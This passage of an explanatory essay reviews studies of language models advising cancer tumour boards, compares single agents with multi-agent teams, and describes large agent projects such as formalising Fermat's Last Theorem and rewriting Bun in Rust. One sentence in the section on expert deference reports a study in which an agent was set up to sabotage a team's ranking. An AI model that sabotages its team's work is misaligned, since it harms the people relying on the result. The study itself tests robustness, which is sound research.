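- **Hyderabad, 106 cases of many cancers.** ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a prospective, blinded study in which GPT-4 or GPT-5 answered cases in parallel with the board. They agreed fully on 55% of the main questions, partly on 33% and not at all on 12%. Where they partly agreed, the investigators preferred the AI's answer in about 21 cases and the board's in 14, a difference that could easily be chance.
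- **242 gynaecological cancers.** In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, two blinded raters gave the board top marks in 71% of their ratings and the model in 57%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the board was only 0.26 to 0.33. When the researchers repeated the same case, the model's advice changed in a clinically meaningful way 63% of the time.
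- **100 gastrointestinal cancers.** *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* asked GPT-5 to answer either as one kind of specialist or as a whole board. The single specialists agreed with the real board in 78–84% of cases and the simulated board in 83%. Telling a model which expert to be apparently changes how it writes more than what it recommends.

The type of cancer probably explains some of the variation. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 earlier studies with 3,845 cases. Agreement reached 94% for breast cancer and 93% for prostate cancer, where doctors can often follow detailed guidelines, but fell to between 20% and 60% for complex cases of sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. The studies' methods were often weak. Only eight hid from the judges whether advice came from a person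 or a model, and only four separated trivial disagreements from serious ones.

### What agreement with a board means

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how easy it was to achieve. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers, the models' recommendations matched the board's about 60–70% of the time. But the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's category in 72% of them.

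Boards can also be wrong, and two good boards may disagree about the same patient. If they agree only 75% of the time, a model that agrees with one of them 75% of the time could be as good as another board. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking AI for Clinical Oncology decisioNmaking (BEACON)* should help by comparing leading models with two independent boards for each type of cancer on 100 invented cases. The study is due to finish in March 2027.

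Ideally, studies would measure how patients fared, but the Split study measured only the quality of advice, and Konzmann and colleagues mention just one study that analysed survival. There is more evidence on survival for human boards. *Multidisciplinary team management and the survival of head and neck cancer patients* combined data on more than 42,000 patients and linked team care to about 13% better overall survival. Some of that difference may be because hospitals with good teams are also better in other ways.

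People may not follow even excellent advice. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* reviewed studies of breast cancer and found that patients received the treatment their tumor board recommended in 17% to 93% of cases. The most common reason for a difference was patient preference.

An AI might also be useful to a board even if its advice often differs from the board's decisions. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board made decisions on 17 patients and then looked at advice from two small, locally run models. The models' advice matched the board's choice of first treatment in only six and seven cases, respectively. But in one case, a model's advice included a follow-up examination that nobody had done, and the board changed its plan. The AI was added to a full panel, so this benefit doesn't show that it could replace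 a member.

### The specialists' work behind each case

In most of these tests, specialists had already done much of the work before the AI saw the case. The Split reports were messy and sometimes incomplete, but a radiologist had interpreted the scans and a pathologist had examined the tissue. The AI replaced the meeting but not all the specialists who attended it. The equivalent for the satellite would be giving a model the heat engineer's test results and asking what to do about them.

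*Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm et al., 2026) tested models on notes from patients' records instead of a prepared case. Doctors rated the models' summaries fairly well but gave the treatment recommendations average scores of only 2.0 to 3.6 out of 5. The models tended to recommend too many steps and overly aggressive treatment. In one case, the tumor board had recommended an endoscopy with a biopsy, while the model planned treatment for advanced prostate cancer, probably because its input contained only one old report.

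These marks aren't directly comparable with those from Split. In at least some of the hospitals, the raters checked whether the advice matched the board's decision, so they could mark down sensible extra advice that the Split graders might have rewarded. Still, the failures show how much depends on project state, which for a patient means the history of tests, treatments and decisions. When a record was too long for the model's context window, the researchers kept only the most recent notes. Konzmann and colleagues also found that models' advice often differed from the boards' decisions because the models lacked information the board members had, such as that a patient was frail or that the local hospital couldn't provide a treatment.

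### Translation, waiting and conflicting aims

These studies provide more evidence about translation than about the other three problems of dividing work. A commercial employee with AI could write a proposal with technical content, and a model could combine reports from several medical specialties into one plan. The studies provide much less evidence about project state, because the Procter & Gamble projects lasted a day, so there was hardly any history to lose, and most of the medical tests supplied the history in advance.

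The research almost entirely omits time spent waiting. Procter & Gamble's managers complained that the departments couldn't find time to meet, but the experiment gave every pair a free day together. In ordinary work, a pair might wait a week for that day, so the experiment probably understates the advantage of working alone with AI. In hospitals, Yim and colleagues report that preparing one case takes a doctor from five minutes to more than an hour. None of the 31 studies in Konzmann's review measured whether AI saved any of that time. *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* describes a trial in Guangzhou that should provide some evidence. It randomly assigns junior doctors to write board reports with or without AI and compares their speed and accuracy.

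None of the studies measured conflicting aims. Each Procter & Gamble pair submitted one proposal and shared the credit, so neither member had a reason to inflate a number or protect a budget. On the satellite, the power engineer and the heat engineer wanted the same outside panel. If the structure engineer gets the heat calculations from an AI, the team may avoid that argument and save time. But the heat engineer also read the power table without being asked and noticed 7.5 extra watts. A model that only answers the structure engineer's questions won't detect them unless someone gives it the table.

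## Choosing between one AI agent and several

A company that has replaced its heat engineer with a language model might eventually let AI do the work of all six specialists. It could give the whole satellite to one agent or run six copies, one for each specialty. Every copy has the same general knowledge because it has the same weights, but the two arrangements differ in how much each copy has read about this satellite.

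### What copies share

Copies of a model share a vocabulary, but each has its own context window. Suppose the optics copy builds up a record of 150,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and sends the structure copy a 300-token message about where to put the camera. The message is only 0.2% as long as the record, so the optics copy has to predict which details the structure copy will need. The structure copy could instead read the whole record, far faster than a person could. But if all six copies read all six records, each window is as full as a single agent's would be, and the company pays to process the same text six times.

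Copies of a model share the same knowledge and vocabulary, but they can still interpret instructions differently and so make different decisions. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* recounts an example from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Two agents each build part of a Flappy Bird clone. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Both agents presumably know both games, but each fills a gap in its instructions differently.

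A single agent doesn't have to send messages, but it loses details when its context window fills and it has to summarise, and its work may get worse before then. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave arithmetic problems to a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, after different amounts of irrelevant text. With 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the model got 6% of the problems wrong, about the same as with none. But in 25.5% of responses it left out the answer line required by an instruction at the start, which it never did without the irrelevant text. The number was still right in 47 of those 51 responses. On the satellite, a similar lapse might produce a correct lens calculation that ignores the customer's weight limit.

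### How long one agent should continue

Anchan and Sen treat the choice as a trade-off between the errors that a long record causes and the errors that a handoff causes. In a simplified version of their model, each step of work raises the chance that the next step will fail by *d*, and each handoff to a fresh agent adds a risk *h*. If every agent does *m* steps, the extra risk per step is about *dm*/2 from the growing record plus *h*/*m* from the handoff. The total is smallest when

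*m* = √(2*h*/*d*).

If a handoff adds a 2% risk of error and each step an agent takes raises the risk on every later step by 0.2 percentage points, the agent should hand over after four or five steps. With a better model, for which each step adds only 0.02 points, it should continue for about 14. If a longer record does no harm, handing over never helps. The best division of work can therefore change whenever a new model comes out.

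To test the full model, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance through a list of transactions. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent had to find the amounts in its record or in a note. One system used a single agent throughout. The other started a fresh agent every five transactions and gave it a short note from the previous one. From separate measurements of the two kinds of error, they predicted that the second system would start to outperform the first at about 10 transactions.

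| Transactions | Final balance correct, one agent | Final balance correct, fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The fresh agents won at every length, but both systems usually failed on long lists. Anchan and Sen tested nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the length at which the other system starts to win. The task also suits handoffs unusually well, because they knew in advance that a note had to contain the balance, the open items and the last twelve transactions. Satellite designers can't predict which rejected ideas will matter five months later.

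### Comparisons with equal computing

Teams of agents usually use much more computing than one agent, so a team may do better only because it used more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. In others, the agents debated, worked under a central coordinator, or worked under a coordinator while also talking to each other.

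The table covers five of the six sets of tasks. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Success with one agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

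Unlike most of the Minecraft tasks, the financial tasks divide naturally, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

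Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust result, but it has exceptions. Having agents debate slightly improved performance on the office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time. On command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34% of the time, adding a central coordinator reduced success by 19%.

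They used the agents' working records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. This measure of errors was 17.2 times the single-agent level when agents worked separately, and 4.4 times with a central coordinator. But the teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the error measure didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis included other factors.

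The statistical model behind these findings explains only a modest share of the variation in held-out results (R² = 0.373). A simpler version using only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents did almost as well (R² = 0.360). The full version correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, but these came from the same sets of tasks as the data used to fit it. The newest language models in the study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now more than a year old, and the average trial used only 4,800 reasoning tokens. The contrast between tasks that divide easily and tasks that don't will probably hold for longer than the 45% threshold.

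More recent comparisons also suggest that much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from extra computing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies, with 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one model. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the model could answer several times and combine its answers.

In one of the nine studies, a debate among five agents was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a simple vote on the agents' first answers, taken before they debated. Averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests, the single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and the vote 74.7%.

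Debate is also expensive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that *K* agents debating for *T* rounds, each reading the others' latest messages, use as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If *r* is a half, five agents debating for two rounds cost as much as 20 separate answers.

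A theoretical argument supports the single agent too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from the fact that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly will therefore do at least as well as a team that passes summaries between its members. Anchan and Sen point out that this assumes a long record doesn't make the agent worse. When Tran and Kiela badly corrupted the agents' text, the teams did better than the single agent.

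In other tests, a team only matches a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The team got the same score as the single agent, 0.739, even with two to three times as much computing.

Comparing one agent with several on equal budgets is the right way to test whether communication between agents helps. Equal budgets matter less to a company with a deadline, which may be happy to pay for ten agents if the work divides into ten parts.

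### When each agent has different facts

In many of these tests, every agent receives the same question and material, but each agent on a satellite team would know things that the others didn't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that test this situation.

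In one task, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so it looks like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

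Across 15 models, groups of agents with the information divided among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the information did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. Groups of people also tend to fail these tasks, known as hidden profiles, but a lack of shared vocabulary can't explain the failures when the group members are copies of one model.

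Li and colleagues then tried several remedies with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks:

| Change | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Tell the agents that their information may differ | 37% |
| Tell the agents to share everything | 47% |
| Make one of the four agents argue against the others | 49% |
| Make every agent disclose all its facts before discussion | 97% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but often settled on an answer before sharing the important ones. More discussion didn't reliably help, as accuracy fell to 13% when the agents had 20 rounds instead of 15. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although groups of different sizes had different tasks.

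Most of the 65 tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and rarely without them, so the gap should be smaller in ordinary projects, as with the experiments on people. But in August 2026, *Consilience* (2026) still described existing methods as partial solutions to the problem. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own hidden-profile test, which used one open model, agents that debated did worse than guessing among the four options.

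Sharing every fact may not be enough if the agents then have to compute something together. *SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among groups of agents and ran 1,620 experiments. The agents exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to turn them into a correct answer. On the hardest problems, no group of more than 50 agents succeeded. Sometimes one agent began to lead without being told to, which made the results worse on complex problems.

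Sharing all information with agents also has risks, at least when they have separate interests. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tests current models in simulated markets. In auctions, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains with less information, but only 64.1% with all of it. Grok 4.7 fell further, from 97.4% to 62.1%. In a trading game, more detail hurt GPT-6 Sol but helped the weaker GPT-6 Luna. Agents designing a satellite should have a common goal, so the auction results may not apply to them. But the results suggest that a company should test how much its agents need to know, even with the newest models.

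### When one agent knows best

Teams can also fail after a member has found the right answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models answer questions from five tests, discuss them for four rounds and then vote. They reported that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a very demanding standard, the score a team would get if it could always pick out a member with the right answer when there was one.

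| Test | Team | Best single model | Team told which model is best on each question | Perfect choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The 41.1% is the relative gap between 28.0% and 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The best single model falls short of the same target by 39%, so discussion can't explain most of the gap. With only 100 questions per test, differences of one or two points are too small to mean much. On MATH-500, though, the team did clearly worse than its best member. Teams that knew which member was best on each question beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but a company usually wouldn't have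 that information.

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of older, cheaper models a ranking task and told them which agent had the expert's information. The agents often compromised anyway. In one discussion about what to take on a trek across the Moon, the expert explained that spacesuits already control temperature and that a heater should stay low on the list. Another agent acknowledged the point and proposed moving the heater up to eighth place. Teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert, and larger teams did worse. But compromising also meant that an agent trying to sabotage the ranking had little effect.

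### Evidence in favour of teams

The clearest gains come when an expert in the task divides it well. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task about investors' transactions in long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and took the most common answer. An expert then gave each investor's transactions to separate agents that extracted the figures and did the calculations, with ordinary code controlling the order of work. The score rose to 96.5, while the cost increased only from $478 to $555. Systems that chose their own division gained at most 6.6 points. The same expert design barely helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, so a good division can't make up for agents that fail even at small pieces.

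Smaller models working as a team can also compete with larger ones. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a coordinator with a few specialised helpers matched or beat much larger single models from the same family, Qwen, on tasks that required tools such as web search. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test set for agents in changing environments, delegation also helped a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers note that delegation may help less with models trained to handle long tasks alone.

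It isn't clear which members of a team most need to be good. The Qwen study found that the coordinator's ability mattered most. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research, where strong helpers under a weak coordinator did better than weak helpers under a strong one.

Some much larger groups have worked well. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents. Groups whose agents worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than groups with a central coordinator and 44% better than groups with complete freedom. Weaker models did better with a rigid structure. Quality didn't fall detectably as groups grew to 256 agents, whereas it collapsed in Silo-Bench. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because each agent in Silo-Bench had data that the others needed. But Dochkina compared groups only with each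 other and didn't compare them with a single agent. The steady quality may also mean that the extra agents added very little.

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent had several others search for information in parallel. On the company's internal test, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent using the same model as the lead. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a typical single agent uses four times as many. Part of the team's advantage must therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Research suits parallel work because two agents can read different web pages without interfering with each other.

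### Cognition and Anthropic

Around the same time, Walden Yan of Cognition published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. The post recommended giving agents the full record of earlier work instead of separate messages, according to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*. In a session described in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared passing work between agents to a game of telephone.

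The two companies disagreed less than the title suggests. Cognition's agents write software, where every change can conflict with another, while Anthropic's agents were mostly reading. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, drew the same distinction in a comparison summarised in Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*.

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) updated its earlier advice, saying that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways. According to the blog gu-log, one agent reviews another's code without seeing how it was written, an agent can ask a model from a different company for advice, and a manager agent can divide up a large job. In all three cases, only one agent makes the changes, while the others contribute ideas.

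Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* now advises developers to start with one agent. It reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work, and that some developers spent months building a team before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. It recommends several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material fills the context window, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when agents need different tools or instructions. It also says that parallel agents mainly make a search more thorough, and often take longer overall because they do so much more work.

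Anthropic suggests considering splitting work among several agents when one agent has more than about 15 to 20 tools, but Kim and colleagues found signs that teams waste more effort on tasks with many tools. Neither claim is firm. Anthropic also suggests a simpler remedy, letting a single agent search for the tools it needs.

### Rules for choosing

For the satellite, this evidence suggests the following approach:

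- **Start with one agent and measure how it fails.** A second agent may help if the first one forgets instructions or runs out of room. It probably won't help if the first one can't do the heat calculation even with a nearly empty window.
- **Give the single agent the same budget as the team.** Let it try several times or work for longer before concluding that the team is better.
- **Divide the work by what an agent has to know.** Anthropic found that separate agents for planning, programming, testing and review spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. If the satellite needs two agents, the division that left two teams of engineers with only one shared dependency should also suit them.
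- **Hand over at points where a short note is enough.** A finished table of power use is easier to pass on than a half-finished argument about where the camera should go.
- **Collect the facts before anyone recommends an option.** This is the same remedy as for human teams, and the list should include rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them.
- **Let many agents read but only one change each part.** Six agents can look for a better amplifier at the same time, but if two of them edit the frame, their changes may not fit together.
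- **Don't average an expert's answer with everyone else's.** If one agent has the test results for the lenses, it should decide questions about focus.
- **Repeat the comparison when the model changes.** A model that copes better with long records needs fewer handoffs, so last year's team of six may now be slower and more expensive than one agent.

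## Organising many copies of one AI on a single project

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in short trials. In August 2026, by contrast, agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would take almost two years to write that much, and would fill its context window many times over. On a project of that size, the practical question is how to organise many copies.

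### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. To *formalise* a proof is to rewrite it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step, including those that mathematicians skip. Dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude formalised this proof in 11 days, a task that Anthropic says people expected to take years.

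The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they also lost track of dependencies and repeated each other's work. They all had the same general knowledge, so a gap between specialties can't have been the problem.

The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University. Work there is divided into cards, each of which holds one statement and, eventually, its proof. An agent that found a statement too hard could split it into smaller ones, and the platform linked the new cards to the original in a shared graph. Agents could query this graph for unproved cards that were ready to work on. Each card also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for existing results and avoid proving them again.

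Lean checked each card separately, assuming the statements below it were true, so one agent could prove that A follows from B and C while others were still working on B and C. But B might be false, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that on the ninth day an agent found a false statement at about 10 a.m., and that the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch by 1 p.m. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing that a certain case worked, but another reviewer calculated the case and found that it didn't.

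The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, whose group designed Prove2Me, occasionally told the agents what to do first. People also decided to change platforms, which probably mattered more than any of his instructions.

Working on separate cards produced modules so isolated that they shared too little, which made the proof harder to maintain, even though modules usually make maintenance easier. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the proof, Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere, with one basic lemma repeated in more than 300 files. After an update to Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

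### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

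The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

That is about nine times as fast. A factor of three comes from needing fewer tokens, which means that the team as a whole wrote only about three times as fast as the first one, with at least ten times as many agents. Many helpers may have been waiting for tasks or for Lean to finish checking. (Output tokens don't measure reading or computing, so this is only a rough sign of idle time.)

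The second team also had a stronger model and a large head start. Anthropic supplied 60 statements: the theorem and 59 milestones towards it. The agents also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Finding milestones that are true and lead to the theorem is a large part of the planning, as the false statements in August suggest.

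The second run shows that 1,000 agents can now coordinate using general-purpose tools, at least when somebody has already planned the steps. It doesn't show that a database and a lead work better than Prove2Me, or that 1,000 agents work better than 50. Testing that would require giving teams of different sizes the same model and the same 60 statements.

### The longest proof in mathematics

People had a larger part in the next project, which concerned finite simple groups. These are the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, and it runs to about 15,000 pages. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that nobody had ever been able to read the whole proof. Mathematicians therefore had to rely partly on each other's word. *Big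 mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, treats trust and consensus as part of the proof's history.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, who credit 31 people in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, write that the agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones. 虎嗅网 reports that the work was divided into about 380 smaller tasks.

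The work exposed many small errors in the published proof, including missing hypotheses. A missing hypothesis is an interface error, because one paper states a result without a condition that its proof needs, and a later paper may use the result where the condition fails. Axiom also had to resolve 34 discrepancies that were more serious. The worst came from a false claim in a 1986 paper. 虎嗅网 reports that Axiom still turned to two specialists in the field, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and worked with them to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

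Nine days later, Axiom released a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the formal version's 16 million lines as a single reusable library, so the heavy duplication in the Fermat proof is probably avoidable.

### Rewriting Bun and the Copilot runtime

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The agents took 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun.)

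Sumner first talked with Claude for three hours about how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then compiled a table showing how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. All the later agents worked from these two documents. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Two minutes into the full run, the agents were interfering with each other because they shared one working copy of the code. One agent set aside all the uncommitted changes, another brought them back, and then a command to discard uncommitted changes ran. Sumner had Claude ban those commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, with one working copy per group because a copy for every agent would have filled the disk.

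Two reviewing agents checked each piece of code before it was added. Later, the agents fixed compiler errors and worked through Bun's tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, a third language, so they could be run on both the old version and the new one. Sumner watched for recurring mistakes and changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Willison (2026) later found evidence that Anthropic's coding agent was running on the new version.

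GitHub took a slower route with the software that runs its Copilot agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub replaced the old code with more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, through 128 batches of changes. Sumner had rejected replacing code gradually because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts, but this approach let GitHub keep releasing new versions throughout.

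*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is GitHub's own account of the migration. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes GitHub's statement that one developer did most of the work, which would once have taken a whole team a year or two. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. The token bill doesn't include the engineer's time or the human review, and other colleagues kept adding features during the migration.

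| Project | Who divided the work | Where the project state was | Checks | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fermat, August** | Agents, by splitting hard statements | Prove2Me's graph | Lean; other agents reviewed statements | Chose the platform and some priorities |
| **Fermat, November** | Lead agent, from 60 supplied statements | Database and code repository | Lean and an automatic grader | Supplied the milestones and 47 lemmas |
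| **Finite simple groups** | Axiom, starting from a blueprint | Blueprint and Lean code | Lean | Directed the agents; helped repair a gap |
| **Bun** | Sumner, mostly file by file | Two written guides and the code | AI reviewers, compiler and existing tests | Planned the work and changed the instructions |
| **Copilot runtime** | Mostly one engineer, in 128 batches | The code, part old and part new | Automated tests and human review | Led the port and reviewed changes |

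### What agents borrow from human organisations

Written records matter most in these accounts. A team of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs. If each pair needed half a second to coordinate and only one pair could talk at a time, the conversations would take about 69 hours, more than twice as long as the November run. With a shared database, each agent only has to read and update it.

A record has to stay accurate as the project changes. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) list what goes wrong in long formalisations: statements drift from their intended meaning, dependencies become tangled, agents lose context, and local repairs damage distant parts. Their system keeps the plan, the explanations and the current proof in a single file. Different agents build the file, audit it, prove its statements and repair it, and each may change only certain things.

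Software developers have arrived at similar methods. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from a November event, describes a system that keeps the specification outside any agent's context window and tracks which tasks block others. An agent that has been running for a long time can brief a new one and then stop.

Hierarchy also reappears when many agents work together. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they are long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues found in *Worse Together* (2026) that a designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. In the August run, each statement in the graph determined what the agents working below it had to deliver,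 which is part of a manager's job.

Other arrangements that human teams use matter much less for copies of one AI. Brooks's newcomers needed weeks of training from people who knew the technology, but a new copy of Claude already knows algebra and Rust, and only has to read about the project. A manager can also correct every copy at once by changing its instructions, as Sumner did. The copies' shared vocabulary helps too, although the agents on the Fermat proof invented labels for parts of the project, such as "N1" and "WM2", which a new copy would have had to look up.

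### Why proofs and code are easier to divide

In Lean, an agent needs only a theorem's statement to use it, so any valid proof by another agent will do. If every theorem follows from the ones it depends on, and none depends on itself, directly or indirectly, the whole proof is correct. Anthropic still rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as one project and ran two outside checkers, because Prove2Me had only checked them one at a time.

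Ordinary review wouldn't be reliable enough for a project of this size. If reviewers were right about each theorem 99.99% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all 29,511 theorems were correct would be about 5%.

Code is harder to check than a proof. One piece of the new Bun compiled without errors, but it would have freed memory that another part was still using. A reviewing agent caught the mistake. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, but they take little effort to run and produce the same result for every agent, and an agent can undo a change that fails.

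No automatic checker like Lean exists for the satellite. Its radio and camera can each pass their own tests, and the pictures may still blur when the two are connected. A thousand agents could run a thousand simulations at once, but none will show the blur if they all leave out the bracket that carries heat between the radio and camera. With real hardware and a single test chamber, a thousand one-day tests would take nearly three years.

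The four projects also began with finished human work. The published proofs and old programs already showed the main parts and how they fitted together. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, made a similar point when he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

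Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project closer to new design. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler from scratch for $20,000, and it can build the Linux operating system. But a compiler's job is well defined, and trying to build Linux quickly shows whether the compiler works.

Agents designing a new satellite would have to discover many of the dependencies themselves. The checks reject an agent's proof if it relies on an undeclared statement, but the satellite's designers may not find out that they have overlooked a dependency until they have built the satellite.

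## Keeping independent checks

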